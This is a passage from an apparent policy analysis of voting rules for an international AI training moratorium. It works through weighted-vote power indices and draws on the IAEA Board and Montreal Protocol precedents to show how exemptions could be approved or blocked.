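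The exact level of the cap could matter more than the principle. If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, a cap of 34% would let the United States block every exemption, because the other countries would have only 66%. With a cap of 33%, they would have 67% and could outvote it. American negotiators would probably care more about this difference than about any other number in the treaty.

### From votes to voting power

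Those examples show why a table of votes is a poor guide to influence. The usual measure of voting power is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. The British scientist Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s.

The index treats a vote as a choice between yes and no. For each member i, one lists every possible combination of yes votes among the other members. The member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would pass with its vote and fail without it. If there are n members, the others can vote in 2<sup>n−1</sup> ways. *Voting in the European Union*, a study of the index in EU decisions, gives two versions. Written with s<sub>i</sub> for the number of combinations in which member i is decisive, they are:

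B<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / 2<sup>n−1</sup>

β<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>)

B is the probability that a member is decisive if all combinations are equally likely. β is that member's share of all decisive votes, so the shares add up to 100%.

In a stylised council of eight members, the United States has 72 votes and China has 10, in line with the latest figures by location, and the other six members have 3 each. The real distribution among other countries is much less even. Whether an exemption needs a simple majority or two-thirds, the United States can pass or block it alone, so it has all the voting power and the other members, including China, have none.

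With a threshold of 85 votes, the United States needs 13 more. The other seven members can supply them in two ways:

- China votes in favour, together with at least one of the six. There are 63 such combinations, since the six can vote in 64 ways and only the one with no support among them falls short.
- China votes against, and at least five of the six vote in favour. There are 7 such combinations.

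The United States is therefore decisive in 70 combinations. China is decisive in 56, those in which the United States and between one and four of the other six are in favour. Each of the six is decisive in only 6 combinations. In one, it alone joins the United States and China, and in the other five, it is one of exactly five of the six that join the United States without China. The total is 70 + 56 + 36 = 162, so the United States has 43% of the voting power, China 35% and each of the others 3.7%.

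The same calculation for other thresholds gives the following shares. The last column shows how often a proposal would pass if every member voted at random:

| Votes needed out of 100 | United States | China | Each of the six others | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50, or two-thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 75 | 95% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 80 | 56% | 12% | 5.3% | 41% |
| 85 | 43% | 35% | 3.7% | 27% |
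| 90 | 29% | 27% | 7.3% | 17% |

With a threshold of 75 votes, China has no more power than a country with less than a third of its chips, because the United States needs only one partner, which can be any other member. Raising the threshold from 80 to 85 votes triples China's power and weakens the six smaller members. They might therefore oppose a higher threshold even though it limits the United States. Higher thresholds also make exemptions rarer, which the members of a moratorium may want.

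The results are very sensitive to the data. If one of China's 10 votes went to the United States, China's share of the power under the 85-vote rule would fall from 35% to 21%. One vote corresponds to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates of smuggling alone vary by six times that amount. Counting chips by operator instead of location would give the United States about 81 votes and each of the six about 1.5, which would cut China's share of the power to 12%.

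Shares of voting power also don't show who can block a decision. In the 85-vote example, the United States and China have fairly similar shares, 43% and 35%, but nothing can pass without the United States, while an American request could pass without China if five of the six others agreed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how states might jointly set rules for AI chips, expects every major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules alone. Otherwise the others could combine against it, for instance to slow down a type of chip it relied on. On present figures, China could block alone only if the threshold were above 90%, and at that level both China and the United States would have a veto.

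### Sharing some votes equally

Instead of raising the threshold, the members could change the weights. They could set aside some votes for equal distribution, like the IMF's basic votes, and let the rest follow compute. With 193 member states, the result would be:

| Votes shared equally | United States | China | A state with no AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 68% | 9.5% | 0.03% |
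| 10% | 65% | 9.1% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 36% | 5.3% | 0.26% |

Dividing 5% of the votes equally among the members would be almost useless to small states, because the United States would still have more than two-thirds of all votes and could approve any exemption alone under a two-thirds rule. It would lose that ability once the equally divided portion passed about 7.5%. That portion would have to reach about 31% to bring the United States below half of the votes, and about 54% before the other members could approve an exemption against its wishes.

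Forethought's proposed AI project would divide 5% of the equity equally among countries that follow its rules and another 5% among them by population. The 52% American share is a negotiating figure, not one calculated from a count of chips. Members of a moratorium could likewise agree on vote shares that everyone could accept without counting chips, but they would then have no rule for changing those shares.

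### Square roots of chips

Another way to narrow the gaps is to make votes proportional to the square root of compute. In the eight-member example, the square roots are about 8.5 for the United States, 3.2 for China and 1.7 for each of the others. The United States then has 38.5% of the votes:

| Member | Share of votes | Voting power, simple majority | Voting power, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
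| United States | 38.5% | 61% | 39% |
| China | 14.3% | 7% | 17% |
| Each of the six others | 7.9% | 5% | 7% |

Under a two-thirds rule, voting power is close to the share of votes. The United States could block any exemption, since the others together have only 61.5% of the votes, but it would need partners to approve one. Under a simple majority rule, its power could be much greater than its share of votes.

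Penrose's theory does not support weighting votes by the square root of compute, though this looks like a reasonable compromise. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), a paper on voting in the EU, explains that the theory uses the square root of population to give every citizen the same influence. Chips do not vote on their country's position and so have no individual influence to equalise, which means the theory gives no reason to prefer the square root of compute over any other formula.

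Without that justification, the square root is just one possible exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the United States 72% of the votes in the eight-member example, and an exponent of 0 gives every member 12.5%. The IMF's 0.95 would give the United States 69%. Negotiators could reach almost any result by choosing an exponent between 0 and 1.

Weighting votes by the square root of compute would also reward the leading power for spreading its chips among allies. If American companies moved 9 of the country's 72 points of compute to an ally with 3 points, the two countries' combined weight would rise from 10.2 to 11.4, although the world would have no more chips. American companies already run many of the data centres abroad, so this would not be hard to arrange.

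### What the index assumes

The Penrose–Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) states this assumption explicitly, and *Voting in the European Union* stresses that the index measures potential power, not actual power. The index may be suitable for designing a treaty, since nobody knows in advance what each member will want, but it can give strange results when many members vote.

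In the case where 193 states share half the votes equally and the United States has 36% of the total, the United States has almost all the voting power on the index under a simple majority. This is because, if the other 192 states each decide by coin toss, their votes nearly always split fairly evenly and the United States decides the result. In practice, governments vote in groups, as they did when 79 countries voted for the Russian draft on AI in November 2026 and 57 voted against it. A large enough bloc could outvote a member with 36%.

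The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on members joining a group in favour one at a time. The member whose arrival turns a losing group into a winning one is pivotal, and each member's score is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, as *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains. For the eight-member council with a threshold of 85, the index gives the United States 54%, China 25% and each of the others 3.6%. The American lead over China is much larger than on the Penrose–Banzhaf index with the same votes and threshold. According to *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), the Penrose–Banzhaf index suits voters who decide independently, while the Shapley–Shubik index suits those with similar standards. The United States and China fit neither description well when one of them asks for an exemption.

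In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared the theory with real elections and found that opinion was usually not evenly divided, although Penrose's rule assumes that it is. In their data, the weights that equalise people's influence were close to proportional to the number of voters, rising with roughly its 0.9 power rather than its square root. This counts against square-root weights for population too.

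None of these objections affects the simplest results. A member with 72% of the votes can pass anything that needs two-thirds, however the other members vote. In the calculations, though, every member can vote on every request, including its own. If the United States were the applicant, its 72% of the votes would count in favour before any other government had voted.

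## Reserved seats with equal votes: the IAEA Board of Governors

A treaty can also give leading powers extra influence by guaranteeing them seats on the deciding body, while giving every seat one vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear technology, has worked this way since 1957. In practice the United States always has a seat on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, but the US vote counts no more than Niger's. A moratorium with such a council would not need an exact count of each country's chips. Its members would only have to agree on which states are the most advanced, though even that has been contentious at the IAEA.

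### How Article VI fills the seats

Each of the IAEA's member countries, of which there are about 180, has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Board does most of the governing between meetings. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute sets out two ways of filling the Board's seats.

Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and other source materials. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the ten. This currently adds one country each from Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, making 13 designated members.

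The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms:

| Area | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| Seats that several areas share | 2 |

An elected member cannot stand for the next term, but the Board can designate the same country every year. If the other 165 or so members took equal turns in the 22 elected seats, each would serve two years in every fifteen. A country designated every year would therefore cast about seven and a half times as many votes as one of these members. The voting gap between large and small members at the IMF is far larger.

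However, countries in some regions wait longer than others for a turn on the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, quotes a calculation that Pakistan presented in 1977. By that calculation, countries in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average, and countries elsewhere less than six.

Most Board decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and 24 members make a quorum. Decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority. Forethought lists the same threshold for electing the Director General and reconsidering rejected amendments. The Board can also decide, by a simple majority, to require two-thirds for other kinds of questions. If an AI council had this power, a bare majority could make exemptions harder to grant, but a later majority might try to reverse the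 change. Setting the threshold for exemptions in the treaty itself would be safer.

### From a majority of the seats to a third

The advanced countries once had most of the seats. In 1957 the Board had ten members designated for their technology, two from a list of uranium producers and one supplier of technical assistance. India's delegate had warned during the negotiations that a Board dominated by industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. As more countries joined the IAEA, its members enlarged the Board, mainly by adding elected seats:

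| Year | All seats | Designated seats | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 57% |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 52% |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 35% |
| 1984 | 35 | 13 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 43 | 18 | 42% |

Elections alone did not give poorer regions fair representation. The original Statute left three elected seats open to any area, and African candidates kept losing the elections for them. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, but at the same session it again elected no African country. The United Kingdom then proposed that two African states attend the Board without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although some Board members called this "second-class membership", according to Mayhew. The amendment took effect in 1963 and reserved three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. If an AI treaty let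 its members elect a council without regional quotas, candidates from a whole region could keep losing in the same way.

The 13 designated members now hold 37% of the Board's 35 seats, just enough to block a two-thirds decision if they vote together. If all members vote, such a decision needs 24 votes, so 12 opponents can stop it. In 1985 Belgium said that no reform of the Board had any chance unless it preserved a "blocking third", however regrettable that might seem.

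### Who counts as most advanced

The Statute does not define "most advanced". Egypt suggested in 1956 that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it, but the drafters did not add this requirement. The Board's chair usually consults governments and proposes a list, which the Board approves. The designated members sit on the outgoing Board, so they take part in choosing the next designated members, and they are usually chosen again.

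Nine countries had designated seats in 1957, 1963 and 1973: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except South Africa have kept them, with Russia in the Soviet seat. West Germany also had a designated seat by 1973, and China gained one in 1984. Argentina and Brazil take turns in the Latin American seat, and several smaller Western European countries share another. In 1969, the United States described the Board as having "11 de facto permanent members". Iran has complained since 2015 that these members keep themselves on the Board.

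Governments have tried several times to replace this judgement with a measurement. In 1982 Spain proposed designating the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures the IAEA had verified. The proposal also tied the number of designated seats to the size of the membership, which would have raised it to 20 in 1983 and 23 by 1987. In 1988 a working group compared six bases for dividing the seats among areas (the number of states, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and payments to the budget) and concluded that relying on any one of them was futile.

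In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria, but its members could not agree on how much each should count. An AI council would probably have the same argument over chips, models and chip factories.

Adding a new leading power has been much easier. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, governments had already spent seven years arguing about elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, but the Board agreed to add a designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion". No country had to give up a seat, and leaving out a country with nuclear weapons would have been awkward. This is encouraging for an AI treaty, because a new frontier developer could appear in another country within a few years.

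### The dispute over South Africa in 1977

The Board has also removed an advanced country, South Africa, which had held the African seat since 1957. South Africa mined uranium on a large scale, ran a research reactor and was developing its own enrichment method, and no other African country had a comparable programme. But its government enforced apartheid, had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was suspected of wanting nuclear weapons. In June 1977 the Board voted to designate Egypt instead, which had one small research reactor. Western governments objected that the Statute mentions technology but not a government's conduct.

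The decision had a strong moral case but was hard to reconcile with the text. It also gave the other members no more control over South Africa's programme, which produced its first nuclear device within a few years. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, joined the treaty in 1991 and regained the seat after apartheid ended.

Washington and Beijing would notice that a majority of such a board can reinterpret a technical test to exclude a member it dislikes. An AI treaty could reassure them by naming them as permanent members of the council, but names go out of date. The 1957 Statute named Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as uranium producers that would take turns in two seats. Belgium's claim depended largely on mines in the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but the members did not abolish this category until 1973.

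### The 1999 amendment and countries without a region

In 1999, after 22 years of negotiation, the General Conference agreed to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) records an earlier attempt by the Board's chair to settle three linked disputes in one package: the size of the Board, the criteria for designation and the assignment of every country to an area. The package failed when African countries made rival proposals.

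The 1999 amendment is still not in force. Two-thirds of all members have to accept it, which Mayhew puts at 120 countries, and only 68 had done so by 2025. As membership has grown, the requirement has risen from 96 in 2007, or by more than one country a year. Only about one country a year accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025, so the gap has been slowly widening.

Another, harder condition is that the Board must adopt a list assigning every member to an area, and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those present and voting. Arab governments did not want Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia, and the high threshold was one of the concessions needed to reach agreement. Officially, no list exists. When Mayhew asked governments whether there was a draft, some said that its mere existence would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several.

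Without that list, some countries belong to no area group. The General Conference elects Board members by area, so these countries cannot stand for election. Existing members of a group can refuse to admit a country, and the IAEA's staff have no authority to place it in one. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, said in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. In 2023 it listed 17 countries without a group, and 12 remain. Article IV of the IAEA's Statute bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, in almost the same words as the UN Charter. The excluded countries argue that this should at least entitle them to be candidates.

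In 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, for a resolution on restoring sovereign equality, but the resolution could only encourage the groups to be flexible. A proposal the following year would have created a firmer incentive by requiring a group that left a country's application unanswered to give up one nomination, once, so that a country without a group could take the seat. Governments did not adopt it.

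Kazakhstan had more success by threatening a contest. Before the 2025 General Conference, it announced it would stand against the Philippines for the Far East seat. Other governments feared the dispute would disrupt the meeting. After hurried negotiations in the hall, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan if nobody objected by November, and Kazakhstan is now a member of the group.

This complaint differs from the one about unequal voting weights, because a country can be entitled to an equal vote and still have no way to get a seat on the body that votes. The drafters of an AI treaty could easily avoid the problem by assigning each state to a region when it joins, with a default group for any state that the others refuse. They would have to do this before the groups exist, because afterwards each group would have seats to protect.

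### Iran and the weight of an abstention

China and Russia both have designated seats on the Board, but they were heavily outvoted when it reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. The Board reported Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained. One member could not vote because it was behind with its contributions.

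Three months earlier the Board had demanded access to Iran's nuclear sites by a similar vote, as Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported. Both resolutions needed only a simple majority of the votes cast. The last two rows compare that with stricter rules:

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 21 | 23 |
| Against | 3 | 3 |
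| Abstaining | 10 | 8 |
| Unable to vote | 1 | 1 |
| Needed for a simple majority of votes cast | 13 | 14 |
| Needed for two-thirds of votes cast | 16 | 18 |
| Needed for two-thirds of all members | 24 | 24 |

If resolutions had needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, both would have failed. The later one would have fallen one vote short, although only three countries opposed it. Such a strict rule would suit training exemptions but work poorly for enforcement, because hesitant governments would end up protecting a state that had broken the ban. An AI council might therefore need a high threshold for exemptions and a lower one for findings of non-compliance.

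The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes Iran's complaint that the Board had acted without consensus. Iran's allies, however, could lose the Board vote and still block sanctions, which would have to come from the Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely. Russia and China did not use their vetoes in 2006, and a similar report from the Board led to demands on Iran and later to sanctions.

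A training exemption would probably take effect as soon as the council approved it, so neither China nor the United States could wait for a later vote elsewhere to stop the other's run. Great powers' willingness to be outvoted at the IAEA is therefore weak evidence that they would accept equal votes on exemptions.

The Board also does different work from an exemption council. It approves inspection agreements (known as safeguards) and judges whether countries have kept to them, but it cannot let a country without nuclear weapons build them. Standard inspection agreements let a country ask for small amounts of nuclear material to be exempt from inspection, such as up to one kilogram of plutonium in total, and the Board can raise these limits for everyone. The ban on making weapons still applies to the exempt material.

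Article XI of the Statute may be the closest parallel to an exemption application. It lets a member ask the IAEA for help with a civilian nuclear project. The IAEA may send experts to examine the project, with the country's consent. The Board must then consider whether the project is useful and technically feasible, whether its plans, money and staff are adequate, and whether its safety standards are good enough. A council on training exemptions could ask similar questions. But a country that the IAEA turns down can usually look for help elsewhere, while a refusal under a moratorium would forbid the training run.

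### Designated seats for AI

The If Anyone Builds It draft has a 15-seat council that follows the IAEA's Board. If the drafters instead copied the Board directly, with ten worldwide seats for the countries most advanced in AI, the choice of test would change the list considerably. The names below are a rough guide, and the order among the likely candidates is uncertain:

| Test | Clear leaders | Likely candidates for other seats |
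|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the country | United States, China | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom, France, India, Malaysia, United Arab Emirates |
| AI models | United States, China | France, South Korea, United Kingdom, Canada, United Arab Emirates |
| Making chips and the machines for them | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | China, Germany |

Chip-making is the closest equivalent of uranium production in the IAEA's Statute. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belgium argued in 1956 that there would be no agency without the producers of nuclear raw materials. The Dutch could make a similar argument about a moratorium, which would need their help to control the supply of chips. Taiwan's technical claim is even stronger, because its factories make most of the world's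 advanced AI chips. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would almost certainly refuse to join a council on which Taiwan had a seat.

Only the United States and China are far ahead in AI models. Most of the other worldwide seats would go to countries whose companies are well behind, and many of these countries are American allies. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the IAEA's Board. It wanted the seats split equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. China might make the same complaint about a list based on chips or chip-making.

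The most advanced country in Africa or Latin America might have few chips, but it would probably have more AI experts than its neighbours. A lasting regional seat would give its officials time to learn how to assess a training run, whereas an elected member would have to leave after two years.

With 13 designated and 22 elected members, and everyone voting, the groups could do the following:

| Members acting together | Votes | Simple majority (18 votes) | Two-thirds (24 votes) |
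|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | Can neither approve nor block | Can neither approve nor block |
| All designated members | 13 | Can neither approve nor block | Can block |
| All elected members | 22 | Can approve or block | Can block |

Under a simple majority, the elected members could therefore grant an exemption over the objections of every advanced country. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need votes from at least two designated members, and the designated members would need votes from at least eleven elected ones. The United States, where 72% of the world's AI compute is located, would have under 3% of the votes.

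Countries do not divide neatly into advanced and elected members, though, and American allies would make up for some of the difference. The designated members of the IAEA's Board include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, another Western European country, Japan and Australia. Together with the four elected Western European members, they have 12 votes, just enough to block a Chinese request under a two-thirds rule if they all voted against it. China would find it harder to block an American request. Even if all eight countries that abstained on Iran in September had joined the three opponents, they would have had 11 votes, one too few to block it.

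A three-quarters threshold would narrow this gap. An exemption would need 27 of the 35 votes, so any nine members could block it. China could plausibly find eight partners, and the United States could do so easily.

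## Equal power for two groups: the Montreal Protocol

At the IAEA, the designated members can block a two-thirds decision only because they hold just over a third of the seats. A treaty can protect a group more directly with a double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups. In 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agreed to replace a test based on each country's consumption of the restricted chemicals with such a rule. The drafters of a moratorium would face a similar choice between weighting votes by compute and giving states without frontier developers equal power as a group.

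### The consumption test of 1987

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They expected the science to advance, so they let members tighten the cuts later without negotiating a new treaty. A decision to tighten them would bind every member, including any that had voted against it.

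Members had to try for consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, from members that together accounted for at least half of all consumption of the restricted chemicals, according to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1986 the United States and the European Community each used roughly 30% of the world's CFCs, so under the consumption requirement they could block a decision together but not alone.

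Cancelling a cut was harder. The treaty scheduled a 50% reduction in CFC use for 1998, which the members could cancel only if two-thirds of them agreed and those in favour accounted for at least two-thirds of total consumption. An earlier draft from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set the consumption threshold at only half.

A training exemption also loosens a limit, so the stricter test would be the natural one to copy. No country used a third of the world's CFCs, but the United States has 72% of AI compute. If the test counted compute instead of CFCs, the United States would meet the two-thirds threshold by itself, and the other countries could not meet it without US compute. Approval would still need the votes of two-thirds of the states, but the United States would have a veto that China lacked.

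Another flaw in the consumption test was that a country lost weight as it stopped using CFCs. In June 1990 the members agreed that developed countries would stop by 2000 and developing countries ten years later. If the test had stayed in place, developing countries would have had nearly all the weight during those ten years. Whether the negotiators thought of this is unclear, but it gave developed countries a reason of their own to drop the test. A moratorium that weighted votes by recent large training runs would have the same problem, because the moratorium would stop most of those runs.

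### Bringing in China and India

China took part in the 1987 conference and India sent observers, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), but neither signed the treaty. By June 1990, the treaty's 60 members accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of the chemicals. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, warned a meeting in London that two of the countries still outside the treaty had more than a third of the world's people, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). He did not name them, but only China and India had populations that large.

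Both countries used few CFCs per person and planned to use more. Talbot reports in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that India's use was growing by 30% a year and that China had invested in twelve CFC plants to supply refrigerators, which fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned. Article 5 of the treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. For China's 1.1 billion people, that limit was 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986.

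Under the consumption test, joining would have brought China and India very little influence. All the countries outside the treaty together accounted for less than 10% of consumption, and the test did not count how much a country might use later.

In March 1990 the negotiators had before them two new versions of the voting rule, both given in UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. One kept the consumption test and also required a two-thirds majority of the developing countries voting. The other dropped the consumption test without replacing it. The rule was still unsettled in late May, when UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990) listed it for attention.

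In London the members chose a middle option. They deleted the consumption test and kept the overall two-thirds requirement, but the two-thirds now had to include a majority of the developing countries ("Parties operating under paragraph 1 of Article 5") and a majority of the other parties ("Parties not so operating") (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990).

The attendance in London gives an idea of the difference. Apart from the European Community, 53 members were there, by a rough count 24 developing countries and 29 others. If all of them had voted, each rule would have required the following support:

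| Rule | Developing countries needed if all 29 others agree | Others needed if all 24 developing countries agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 treaty | 7 | 12, with enough consumption to reach half |
| First draft of 1990 | 16 | 12, with enough consumption to reach half |
| Second draft of 1990 | 7 | 12 |
| Rule adopted in London | 13 | 15 |

Under the new rule, the other countries needed the support of nearly twice as many developing countries. The rule also protected those other countries, which could no longer rely on their consumption for voting power.

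India's delegate told the meeting that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate said they would recommend the new text to their governments. China joined in June 1991, when, according to Hansard (1991), the treaty had more than 70 members, and India joined a year later. The amendment took effect in August 1992.

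In Talbot's account, China and India held out for money and for access to the technology that would replace CFCs, and the London meeting offered a fund and some promises on technology. The voting rule was probably not what persuaded them. Equal power for developing countries was part of that package and gave them some control over whether the others kept their promises. The amended treaty says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A developing country that cannot comply for lack of either can notify the secretariat, and the members then decide what to do by the same double majority. Until they meet, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

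### How the rule's effect has changed

The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) still requires a double majority, but the rule now protects a different group. The treaty has 197 member states, of which about 147 are in the developing group. If all members voted, two-thirds would be 132, so the developing countries could pass anything by themselves if there were no group test. The test means they also need 26 of the 50 others. The requirement for a majority of developing countries no longer matters, because a proposal backed by all 50 others would still need 82 developing countries to reach 132, and that is already more than half of the 147.

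The same is true of any treaty in which the smaller group has less than a third of the members. A two-thirds majority of all members then always includes a majority of the larger group, so also requiring a majority of each group protects only the smaller one.

The double majority covers decisions to tighten the limits and decisions about money. It does not cover exemptions, such as those for methyl bromide. The treaty allows exemptions where "the Parties decide" and mentions no groups, so if consensus failed, an ordinary two-thirds vote would be enough. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for sharing power between two groups of states, but exemptions under it have never needed each group's separate approval.

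### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund, set up in London, pays the extra costs developing countries face in giving up the chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million promised if China and India joined, according to Talbot. Tolba had recommended that countries contribute in proportion to their CFC use, but the members chose the scale they already used for the UN budget, so the United States paid 25%.

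An Executive Committee of seven developing countries and seven others decides how to spend the money. Each group chooses its own seven members. The first members from developing countries were Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela. Talbot notes that the size of the American contribution earned the United States a permanent seat, but that seat has one vote, as Ghana's did. At the IMF, a country that contributed a quarter of the money would have had roughly a quarter of the votes.

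Equal power between the groups did not guarantee a voice for every country within them. After the meeting approved the first fourteen members, the delegate of Trinidad and Tobago said that environmental change particularly threatened small islands and low-lying countries, and hoped that decision-making bodies would explicitly represent their interests in future. A moratorium that put Moldova in the same group as India might draw a similar complaint.

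The committee first seeks consensus. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. When all fourteen vote, that means at least ten votes in total and at least four from each group. Any five members can therefore block a decision, as can any four from the same group.

The group test adds little. Of the 1,471 combinations of votes in which at least ten of the fourteen members are in favour, it rules out only the 70 in which one group is unanimous and the other has three members in favour and four against. Almost all of each group's protection comes from the equal division of seats, because neither group can reach ten votes without at least three members of the other.

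The public record shows no formal vote by the committee, and the treaty's members have also adopted every tightening of the limits by consensus. The threat of a blocked vote may have shaped those agreements, but it is hard to tell how much. A country that knows it has only three allies on a committee of fourteen is in a weak bargaining position even without a formal vote.

The protocol's members have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the consulting firm ICF, which evaluated the fund for them in 2012, found it effective and efficient. DeSombre writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty process is by most accounts an "unqualified success". Equal power did not paralyse the fund, as a donor might have feared it would. But the treaty also succeeded for other reasons, above all because chemical companies expected to have substitutes ready within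 a few years. With frontier AI models, nobody can offer a country a substitute that brings the same advantages without the risk.

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses another kind of double majority. Since 1994 its council has had 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of countries that have given 60% of the money. Like the 1987 ozone treaty, this rule combines a count of states with a test of capacity. No donor has given more than 40% of the money, so none can block a decision alone. If the rule used compute instead of money, the United States would again be the only country with a veto of its own.

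### Two groups for AI

Suppose that all 193 UN members joined a moratorium and that an exemption needed a majority in each of two groups, the states with frontier developers and all the others. At present the first group would arguably consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to form a majority, so each would have a veto, even if the treaty didn't explicitly provide for one. The other 191 states could also block an exemption if 96 of them voted against it.

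A double majority would suit the two leading powers better than most of the rules discussed so far, because neither would have to count chips or find allies to stop the other's training run. If the stag-hunt argument is right, each power mainly needs assurance about the other, and a double majority provides it.

A double majority would also protect other states against a deal between the United States and China. The two could approve each other's requests on the two-country council in MIRI's November 2025 draft, but under a double majority they would also need the votes of 96 other governments. Individual states would still not have equal power, because the United States and China would each be decisive about 17 times as often as any other state on the Penrose–Banzhaf index.

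If the drafters copied the London rule exactly, including its overall two-thirds requirement, an exemption would need 129 votes, including those of both leading powers and 127 other states. Then 65 states could block it instead of 96. The drafters might want that extra caution, but it would come from the two-thirds requirement.

A deadlock would also have a different effect under a moratorium. When members of the ozone treaty blocked a tighter limit, the older, weaker limit stayed in place, whereas blocking an exemption to a moratorium would leave the ban in place. Disagreement between the two groups would therefore keep the moratorium strict, but it would also prevent some useful safety experiments.

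A member that doesn't vote loses the veto it would have through a group majority, because the Montreal Protocol counts only members that are present and voting. If China abstained on an American request, the United States would be the only voter in their group and would form a majority alone. China might value being able to let a harmless request through without endorsing it, but it would also lose its veto if its delegate missed the meeting.

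### A third member of the group

Everything changes if the frontier group has more than two members:

| Frontier group | Majority | Votes that block | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 of 2 | 1 | Each has a veto |
| Also the United Kingdom | 2 of 3 | 2 | Washington and London can outvote Beijing |
| Also France | 3 of 4 | 2 | China needs one partner to block |
| Also Japan, South Korea, Germany, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | 6 of 10 | 5 | The United States and five allies have a majority |

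Few definitions in the treaty would matter as much as the one that decides a developer's nationality. Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, is based in London but owned by an American company. China would lose its veto if the treaty counted DeepMind as British, but keep it if DeepMind counted as American.

A wider group would be less bad for the remaining states than for China. In the earlier invented treaty with twenty members, the applicant has six partners who expect access to the finished model, and the rival and twelve other countries oppose the request. The result depends on how many of the partners are in the frontier group, and on whether the twelve vote against or abstain to avoid offending the applicant:

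| Frontier group | If the twelve vote against | If the twelve abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant and rival | Refused by both groups | Refused by the frontier group |
| Applicant, rival and one partner | Refused by the other group | Granted |
| Applicant, rival and all six partners | Refused by the other group | Refused, since nobody in the other group votes in favour |

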